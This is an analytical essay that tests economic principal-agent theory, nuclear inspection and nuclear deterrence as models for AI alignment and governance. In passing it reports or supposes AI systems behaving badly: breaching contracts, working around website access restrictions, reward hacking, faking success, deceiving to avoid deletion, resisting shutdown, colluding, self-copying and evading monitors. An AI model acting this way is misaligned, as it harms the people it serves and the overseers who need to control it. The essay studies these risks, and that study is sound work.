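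AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, looks very similar to the principal-agent problem. Someone delegates a task to a system that may pursue a different result, and nobody can check everything it does. If the match is close enough, AI developers could borrow from decades of research on pay, contracts and audits. They might also be reassured that companies routinely get useful work from self-interested people.

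### How a bonus buys effort that nobody can see

Suppose an employer hires a worker for a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks. He dislikes the effort of working as much as he would dislike losing 10. The employer sees only whether the project succeeded. The worker's pay cannot fall below zero, and he has no better offer elsewhere.

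A fixed wage gives him no reason to work, because he receives it either way. The employer might as well pay nothing and expect 40. If she offers a bonus *b* for success instead, he compares two amounts:

- working brings him 0.8*b* − 10
- shirking brings him 0.4*b*

Working is at least as good for him as not working once 0.4*b* reaches 10, so the smallest bonus that gets him to work is 25. He then expects to receive 20 (0.8 × 25), which leaves him a surplus of 10 after subtracting 10 for his effort. The employer expects to get 80 from the project, pay him 20 and keep 60.

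Economists call the worker's surplus an agency rent. The employer pays it only because she cannot see what he does. If she could, she would pay him 10 for working and keep 70, so a perfect check on his effort is worth at most 10 to her.

| Arrangement | Worker's choice | Worker's surplus | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Shirks | 0 | 40 |
| Bonus of 25 for success | Works | 10 | 60 |
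| Employer sees effort and pays 10 for it | Works | 0 | 70 |
| Bonus of 15 for success, fine of 10 for failure | Works | 0 | 70 |

The last arrangement breaks the rule that pay cannot fall below zero, and it works only if the worker has enough savings to pay the fine.

Bonuses become expensive when results are weak evidence of effort. If the worker succeeded with probability 0.6 even when shirking, the bonus would have to be 50 and the employer would keep only 40. She would do better to pay nothing, let him shirk and keep 60. She always has a tolerable fallback because the worst the worker can do in this model is shirk.

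### What an AI system would work for

A bonus motivates a worker only if the worker wants it. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts promised money for each correct answer, but this made no detectable difference. The models already got every sum right, so the promise could not have improved their addition, but they solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles and had room to improve there. They may have lacked the ability rather than the motive, and none of them could have spent the money.

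AI agents can still behave as if payoffs matter to them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then broke them when that was convenient. Forbidding breaches, or letting agents expect repeated dealings, made breaches less common but often caused a substantial loss of value. Both results make sense if an agent pursues a payoff that is part of its task and ignores one that is merely mentioned.

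The company that runs a model does want money, so principal-agent theory applies to it almost unchanged. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. Suppose a better model costs the provider 10 more to run and raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8. A customer who can't see which model the provider used is in the employer's position, and should pay 25 for each correct answer rather than a flat fee.

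Many providers charge by the token, so they are paid for computation whether or not it helps. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that is paid a share of what its output is worth and privately chooses a model and a token budget. The agent switches models once its share passes a threshold. In simulations based on six pairs of freely downloadable models, customers and agents that used simple learning rules ended up close to the contracts the theory predicts. Such contracts can protect customers from being sold poor work, but they offer much less protection against a model that misleads both the customer and the provider.

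### Fines and dismissal

Some of these difficulties would disappear if developers gave AI systems something to lose, but Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that this could backfire. A system that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and agency law exists to deal with that conflict. If it valued its own freedom, it would have a reason to resist shutdown.

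*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats the continuation of an agent's identity as an incentive, and notes that no earlier contract model for AI had done so. Continuation resembles a permanent job, which a worker will behave well to keep. But a worker who loses his job can look for another, so an agent that wants to continue and faces deletion has more reason than the worker does to deceive whoever makes the decision. A company that has handed an essential operation to an AI agent may also be unable to switch it off without large losses.

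To fine an AI agent, a court would first have to work out which one to fine. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that launches 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models. Three months later, when some of the agents no longer exist, the FBI calls because the household has been using a defence contractor's network.

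Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. It would hold money and compute in its own name, and each of its legal acts would need a secure digital certificate. A court could then fine it, as in the last row of the table. The AI systems in charge would be careful about which other systems they trusted with the certificate, to protect the resources they need for their goals.

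This could deter an AI system whose plans depend on assets that a court can seize. But if the corporation holds 1,000, no fine will deter a crime that brings in 5,000 if the system can move that money out of the court's reach. The proposal also lets AI systems accumulate their own resources, which is one way people could lose control of them.

### Goals set in training

Employers can do little to change what a worker wants, but developers can shape an AI system's goals through training. If training removed all reluctance to work, the cost of effort in the example would be zero and the employer would need no bonus. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think developers might design agents that don't shirk, which would remove one limit on how large a company can grow. But they add that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. An agent that doesn't shirk may still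 work hard towards a goal its employer doesn't share.

The customer, unlike the developer, gets a system that has already been trained. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which language models acted as shopping assistants, and their earlier training could override what the immediate user wanted. Such a customer is like an employer choosing between job applicants, so *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) borrows the remedies that economists suggest for hiring, in which the employer tests applicants or the applicants offer evidence about themselves.

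Many failures have nothing to do with motives. Kolt gives the example of a customer-service agent that misstates company policy because the situation is unfamiliar. Stronger incentives would not prevent this error, because the agent does not know the right answer.

### Why bidding between copies does not help

Competition among applicants does not eliminate the rent in the example. A second worker who offered to do the job for a bonus of 20 would gain 6 by working and 8 by shirking, so he would shirk. Competition helps when the employer can find someone with a smaller incentive problem, such as someone who dislikes the work less. Identical copies of an AI model all have the same incentive problem, so competition among them would not help.

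Copies may also cooperate against the employer. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and similar evidence comes from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. In theory, agents that can read each other's code can also cooperate where people could not trust each other enough to.

Because an AI system can be copied, the employer in the example could run 1,000 copies on test projects before hiring any of them, which she could never do with a person. About 800 successes would mean that the model is working rather than shirking, and about 400 would mean the opposite, so she would hardly need a bonus to find out. But the copies would have to behave the same way on the job as in the test, which is doubtful if a model can recognise a test.

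### What a contract leaves out

An employer may not know exactly what she wants, and every contract leaves out some things that might happen. Economists call such contracts incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, is incomplete in the same way. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to finish the race, but it went round in circles hitting targets instead.

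People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee every situation, because drafting takes effort, or because a court couldn't verify some of the terms. Reward designers leave gaps for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard these gaps as normal rather than as careless engineering. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models, whose range of possible outputs is far too large to specify.

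One useful result from this research is that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the part that is not. A school that pays teachers for test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. Likewise, a developer may need to limit how much it rewards a self-driving car for speed, because it has no good measure of how considerately the car drives.

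Law and custom fill gaps in human contracts, so those gaps do less damage than gaps in an AI system's rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a worker, both rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over. The worker walks round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn, and a reason to avoid it.

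Language models have since learned a great deal about what people condemn, and most could explain why the vase matters. But that knowledge doesn't necessarily give them a reason to act on it. When Claude worked around access restrictions on real websites in 2026, it probably did so more because finishing the task outweighed respecting the restrictions than because it had never learned what restrictions were for.

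Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that a system's willingness to ask for guidance might indicate how well its goals match people's. A well-aligned system loses little by being overruled, since people would mostly choose what it would have chosen anyway. But they acknowledge that a badly aligned system could ask only about the decisions where it already agrees with people.

### Do smarter agents cost more?

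The economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's 2019 scenario, in which AI systems gradually gain influence by doing well at the work people give them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson read it as a claim that agency rents would grow so large that people ended up far worse off, and he found no support for this in the research. He argued that people who delegate twice as much will probably lose about twice as much to rents and still come out ahead. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet the models still produce modest rents. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would be worse off with cleverer ones. On this argument, anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why.

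Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the same research in 2020 and asked Christiano about it. He replied that his scenario did not need unusually high rents. In the worked example, the bonus raises what the employer keeps from 40 to 60, but her share of the total gain falls from 100% to about 86%. If AI systems collect ordinary rents for long enough, people could be richer than before and still have less influence than the AI systems. People would suffer the real loss later, in a conflict over resources, and agency models don't cover what agents do with their earnings.

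Carlier and Davidson also considered an AI system that finds a harmful action nobody expected. The example shows why standard models exclude such actions. Suppose the worker can also fake success. Faking costs him nothing, always earns the bonus and later costs the employer 1,000. With a bonus of 25, he gains 10 by working and 25 by faking, and a larger bonus only makes faking more attractive. An employer who doesn't know he can fake success will offer the bonus and lose heavily. The economist Daniel Garrett told them such a model is easy to write, and that economists may have paid it little attention because its conclusion is so obvious.

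Their search found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson answered that people can always complain that a theory rests on unproven assumptions, and that real employers often don't know what their staff could do. He thought that if such cases mattered much, economists would have had good reason to model them.

Hanson is right that an agent's intelligence alone does not raise agency rents. But the losses in these models are modest largely because the agent can do only a few things, and a more capable AI system could do more. The research therefore provides little evidence about whether a catastrophe is likely. Historians could provide some by building on Hanson's example of a monarch and comparing how often advisers overthrew child rulers and adult rulers.

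### A court above both sides

Nearly all of these models assume that somebody will enforce the contract. A worker who steals can be prosecuted, and an employer who withholds a worker's bonus can be sued. AI systems can't be prosecuted and can't sue. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a standard summary of US agency law, according to which a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. A developer could promise an AI system a reward for good behaviour, but the system would have less reason than a worker to rely on the promise because it could not enforce it in court.

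Carlier and Davidson thought that people could probably enforce contracts with AI systems that were about as capable as humans, and would stop using AI if they found that they could not. That may be too optimistic, since a company might discover the problem only after it had come to depend on the systems, or might keep using them because its competitors did.

Agency theory is therefore most useful in ordinary business, where it can help a customer decide how to pay for AI work and how much to spend on checking it. In a threat model about loss of control, the crucial step comes when courts and employers can no longer penalize the system. Carlier and Davidson suggest that a better guide to that danger is the history of rulers killed by their own guards and of the precautions other rulers took.

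## Nuclear arms control as a model for controlling AI

No court can force a nuclear-armed state to keep a promise, so states that wanted to limit nuclear weapons came to rely on inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to bombs. Since 2023 the heads of AI companies and the UN secretary-general have called for a similar agency for AI.

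Nuclear inspection is a fairly good guide to catching a company or state that breaks an agreement by training a dangerous new model in an enormous data centre, but a poor guide to stopping a thief from copying the weights of an existing model.

### How inspectors account for plutonium and uranium

A state cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large industrial plants, such as reactors or halls of centrifuges. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 depends on this fact. The five states that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI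 Treaties*, counts only ten states that have made no such commitment: those five, and five that belong to no non-proliferation treaty.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity | Standard goal for detecting a diversion |
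|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Within three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

Inspectors check plutonium much as auditors check a bank's money. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 330 kg left. If inspectors measure 321 kg, then 9 kg is missing, which is more than one significant quantity. The gap may be theft or only measurement error. At a large plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error would amount to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and compare each building with its declared design.

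An audit of declared plants cannot reveal a secret one. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, inspectors can now visit suspicious sites much more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system. The older one repeatedly missed secret facilities, though those weapons programmes all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. The IAEA can report violations but cannot punish them. It refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto a response.

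### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The first plan for nuclear control was far more ambitious. In 1946 the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control the world's uranium and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons destroyed first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

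*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz, shows that researchers draw different lessons from this failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make US dominance permanent, and that rivals will find an AI agreement just as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe also blame secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and domestic politics. But they stress that the shock of the bomb led governments between 1944 and 1951 to seriously discuss ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

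Someone who accepts the first reading would not expect a treaty until the United States and China felt equally threatened by AI, while someone who accepts the second would have a detailed plan ready for the next shock. We can't tell from history which advice is better because, as Zaidi and Dafoe caution, this happened only once.

The fairness problem has already come up in proposals for AI. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan by Cullen O'Keefe, would have a group of countries regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits widely and jointly keep essential inputs from countries that stay out. A country outside the group could see this as a cartel, a complaint critics have long made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

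### Chips in the place of uranium

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues proposed an agency like the IAEA to inspect any AI project above a certain capability or compute threshold. That month hundreds of researchers and executives also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea of an agency. Two years later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was still pointing to the IAEA as a guide (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*).

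Such an agency would need something to count, and the usual candidate is advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI in 2024. The paper is mostly critical of the nuclear comparison, but it accepts that bombs and advanced AI models both depend on finite physical inputs.

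Baker makes the most detailed case that inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty. He considers rules about training models on very large numbers of chips, such as requiring developers to stop training once a model reaches a set level of hacking ability. Mechanisms in the chips would help inspectors check compliance. He then asks whether any nuclear agreement overcame obstacles at least as serious as those to checking an AI treaty.

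- **Secrecy.** Countries might have to reveal where their data centres are. Nearly all states have disclosed the sites of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases to each other.
- **Cost.** Baker's rough estimates put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear plants.
- **Lack of precedent.** Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

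Baker concludes that these obstacles are manageable if engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips and governments set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly. He also grants that governments may tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear arms control, because they have treated AI as a lower priority. His test does not account for the possibility that an AI treaty might fail because it faced all at once several obstacles that different nuclear agreements overcame one at a time.

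In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that sees superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty with numerical thresholds that work rather like significant quantities. It would require states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and to ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 16 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would take about five years to reach the training limit, so a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could not break it quickly.

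Physics fixes the amount of plutonium that a bomb needs, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The 10^24 limit would therefore have to fall over time. Each reduction could require another negotiation, unless the treaty let an agency change the limit.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for researchers to invent the inspection tools that military AI lacks. It describes how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, because a treaty banned only the SS-20. No comparable measurement can reveal what an AI system will do. Nuclear arms control is itself in trouble, since New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

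### What researchers use the comparison for

To find out how scholars use the nuclear comparison, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that explicitly draws on nuclear history or policy to give advice about AI. She left out studies that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations or only wanted to extend existing law to a particular use of AI. The 43 works that remained deal with four problems:

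- how societies first respond to a transformative technology
- strategy and competition between states
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety rules

The works on domestic rules are the most optimistic. Some propose that AI developers prove in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, as operators of nuclear plants must. Others discuss nuclear liability law, which typically makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits how much it can owe and requires it to be insured.

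Hatz found three uses of the comparison that do not require AI to be much like nuclear technology. The first is to supply concepts, such as theories of deterrence, that help researchers describe both the similarities and the differences between the two cases. The second is to warn, as when the philosopher Toby Ord rejects plans to postpone work on AI safety until just before powerful AI arrives, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He expects ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate, which would leave rivals close behind and very little time for safety work. The third is to widen the range of policies that people take seriously. Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, so a proposal to put the largest AI data centres under international control is at least not absurd.

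Hatz's distinction answers critics who reject the comparison merely because AI is software. However, her review cannot show that the comparison leads to better policy, because she selected works whose authors already considered it instructive. A risk specific to the third use is that a bold precedent may make a proposal respectable even though AI lacks the features that made such a proposal plausible for uranium.

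### Is AI too unlike uranium?

In June 2023, Afina and Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They added that fears of catastrophe drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing to minorities and other vulnerable people. The danger of nuclear weapons, by contrast, had been clear since Hiroshima.

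The evidence has changed since then. AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, for example, although that does not show they could cause a catastrophe. Governments still lack the shared experience of disaster that helped to produce the IAEA. The physicist Leó Szilárd faced the same difficulty before 1945, when he urged colleagues to keep nuclear fission research secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts and judged that they had limited or ambiguous success at best. His experience shows how hard it is to organise control before a disaster, but he was right that fission could be used to build a bomb.

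Another objection is that AI has too many uses. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military work, because a country can run power stations without ever making bomb-grade material. They see no such line in AI, since a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI but overstate the nuclear divide. The centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce material for bombs, and enriching uranium for an ordinary power station takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Inspectors cope with this by measuring how enriched the uranium is, so they don't have to guess what its owner intends. AI inspectors would need an equally informative measurement of what a model can do.

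Horowitz and Kahn, writing in the magazine AI Frontiers, add that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. But the inspections OpenAI's leaders wanted in 2023 were for superintelligence, which Horowitz and Kahn allow might give its first owner a lasting advantage. Their objection is therefore strong against treating every capable model like a warhead, but weaker against special rules for the most advanced ones.

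Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that anyone can control chips well enough. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese companies may eventually make chips as good as the best foreign ones, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A treaty limited to the largest training runs could tolerate some smuggling, because those runs need so many chips. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain time. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on what governments do with that time, and a year spent making AI systems safer could be valuable even if the controls failed afterwards.

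Critics have suggested several alternatives. Afina and Lewis propose approving AI products much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and having an international panel collect evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Klyman and Piliero prefer limits on behaviour, like the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between US and Soviet warships. They suggest a similar agreement could require countries to announce large training runs. These approaches suit products on sale and states that mostly want to cooperate. None of them would reveal that a country had trained a model in secret, so an agreement to announce training runs would still need inspectors.

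*Today's AI Threat*, a short article (Stanford University, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), argues that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, the slow and uncertain disruption of climate and food supplies that could follow a nuclear war. This better fits the way disinformation gradually weakens a society, but it doesn't help with inspection, because inspectors can't count disinformation as they can count weapons leaving a factory.

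### A stolen file leaves nothing missing

The most serious difference is that people can copy AI models. A thief who takes 9 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 9 kg short, and an audit can find the gap. If a thief copies a file of model weights, the original stays where it was, so an audit would find nothing missing. Mary Hesse's example of heat and fluid applies here, because the audit relies on plutonium being conserved, at least well enough for accounting, and model weights are not conserved.

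Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each makes a one-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the model with 280 gigabytes to spare. A cluster of that size would not exceed the declaration threshold in the 2025 draft treaty. It is far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but a thief could use it to run a stolen one.

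The closest nuclear counterpart to a weights file is a bomb design. Soviet spies obtained the American plutonium design in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and its first test came four years later. Inspectors can observe that kind of industrial work. The developer of a stolen model has already done the equivalent work, so the thief needs only enough chips to run it. The thief can also run the same file every day and pass it on to others, whereas a bomb destroys its plutonium when it is used.

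Once someone has copied a model, nobody can recall the copy. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the developer's safeguards by training the model a little further on dangerous material. The same problem arises if an AI agent copies itself to another server, which may happen without a buyer or smuggler.

Controlling chips would still limit how much a thief could do. If each running copy needs 16 chips, a thousand copies need 16,000, which are expensive and fairly hard to hide. Inspections could therefore help against an AI system that needed a vast number of copies to take over, but they would help much less against a criminal who needed one copy to write malware. Against the criminal, security at the company that holds the weights matters more than counting chips later.

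### What could inspectors count?

Inspectors could judge what a developer is able to build from its chips, but they would also want to know what it has built. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a possible measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text and use the results in shared safety standards. His measure applies to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text.

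Testers run a model on text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's own computer code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If those losses use natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

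Companies would agree on limits and stop at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They didn't specify in the post what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. The nuclear system covers all three, though its response to violations is weak.

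On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it to set a limit. One is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and completed tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, reproduces figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

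| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. A limit on text prediction set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan also argues that a developer can shift the score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. If the test used computer code, for instance, a company might train on less code to stay within the limit while its model improved at other things. A plant manager can't change the weight of plutonium in this way. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed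 Limit*, highlights a related point from the reply, that companies could use a pause to find better training methods.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this loophole using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to those companies, especially since they would respond to a limit by putting more effort into everything it left out.

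Companies also can't yet compare their scores, because each one tests its models on its own private code. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the result. He still finds the measure useful for following one company's models over time. An independent agency could make the scores comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret collection of text and calculating the loss per character instead of per token. The measure would still leave out reinforcement learning.

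AI companies may also reach limits faster than an agency can react. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year. A company whose best model was 0.05 above a limit would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but would take less than four months at the new one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force nearly two years after the first countries signed it.

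Other researchers would rather measure what companies put into AI development. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the compute a company uses to make its models more capable. Companies would have a strong reason to relabel such work as safety research, so Westover and Sheffield define the restricted category broadly and accept that it will include some harmless work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also tracks how a company divides its compute, along with how much of its AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee AI agents.

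Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of them at once, but inspectors would have to weigh them against each other and might disagree about whether a model had passed a limit. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. This resembles the IAEA more than anything else in either company's proposals, but the evaluators are there at the company's invitation, while a treaty obliges governments to admit IAEA inspectors.

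## Nuclear deterrence as a model for rivalry over superintelligence

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades without trusting each other and, for most of that time, without inspectors at each other's missile bases. Strategists usually credit mutual assured destruction (MAD). Each side knew that if it attacked, the other would have enough weapons left to destroy it, so neither could gain by attacking first.

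If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a country's 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 could still destroy 50 cities. Both superpowers kept some missiles in submarines, which an attacker could not find all at once. A country with such forces can wait out a doubtful warning, because it can still retaliate if the warning turns out to be true.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney list what nuclear deterrence requires. An attack must be unmistakable and visible in time, and the victim must know who launched it. Enough of the victim's forces must survive and reach their targets. The weapons must stay under their owners' control, and both sides must understand all of this in advance.

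### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted nuclear deterrence to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, and that if every state expects this, none will openly bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

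In *Superintelligence Strategy*, sabotage would begin with secretly spoiling training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The main activity to be deterred is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Some of the advice is meant to keep the threat stable. States should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also avoid protecting their projects too well. The superpowers made a similar choice in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences and so kept both sides vulnerable.

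| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | Radar and satellites detect missile launches | Rivals must judge progress inside a company |
| Known attacker | Usually clear from the launch site | Unnecessary, because the project itself is the target |
| Surviving forces | Submarines can retaliate after an attack | The saboteur acts first, but needs tools that still work |
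| Reliable response | A few warheads do enormous damage | The project may recover |
| Control of the weapon | A warhead cannot launch itself | An AI system may act against its owner |

In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that MAIM is a threat to act before the danger exists rather than to retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't matter much whether a victim can identify the saboteur. A government whose training runs keep failing has a reason to change course even if it never finds out who is responsible.

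This answers the objection about unknown attackers, but it also makes the long nuclear peace weak evidence for MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to keep one ready. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

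### Seeing the moment to act

In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb test. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior US officials still did not want to believe that their monopoly had ended. The essay adds that there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence.

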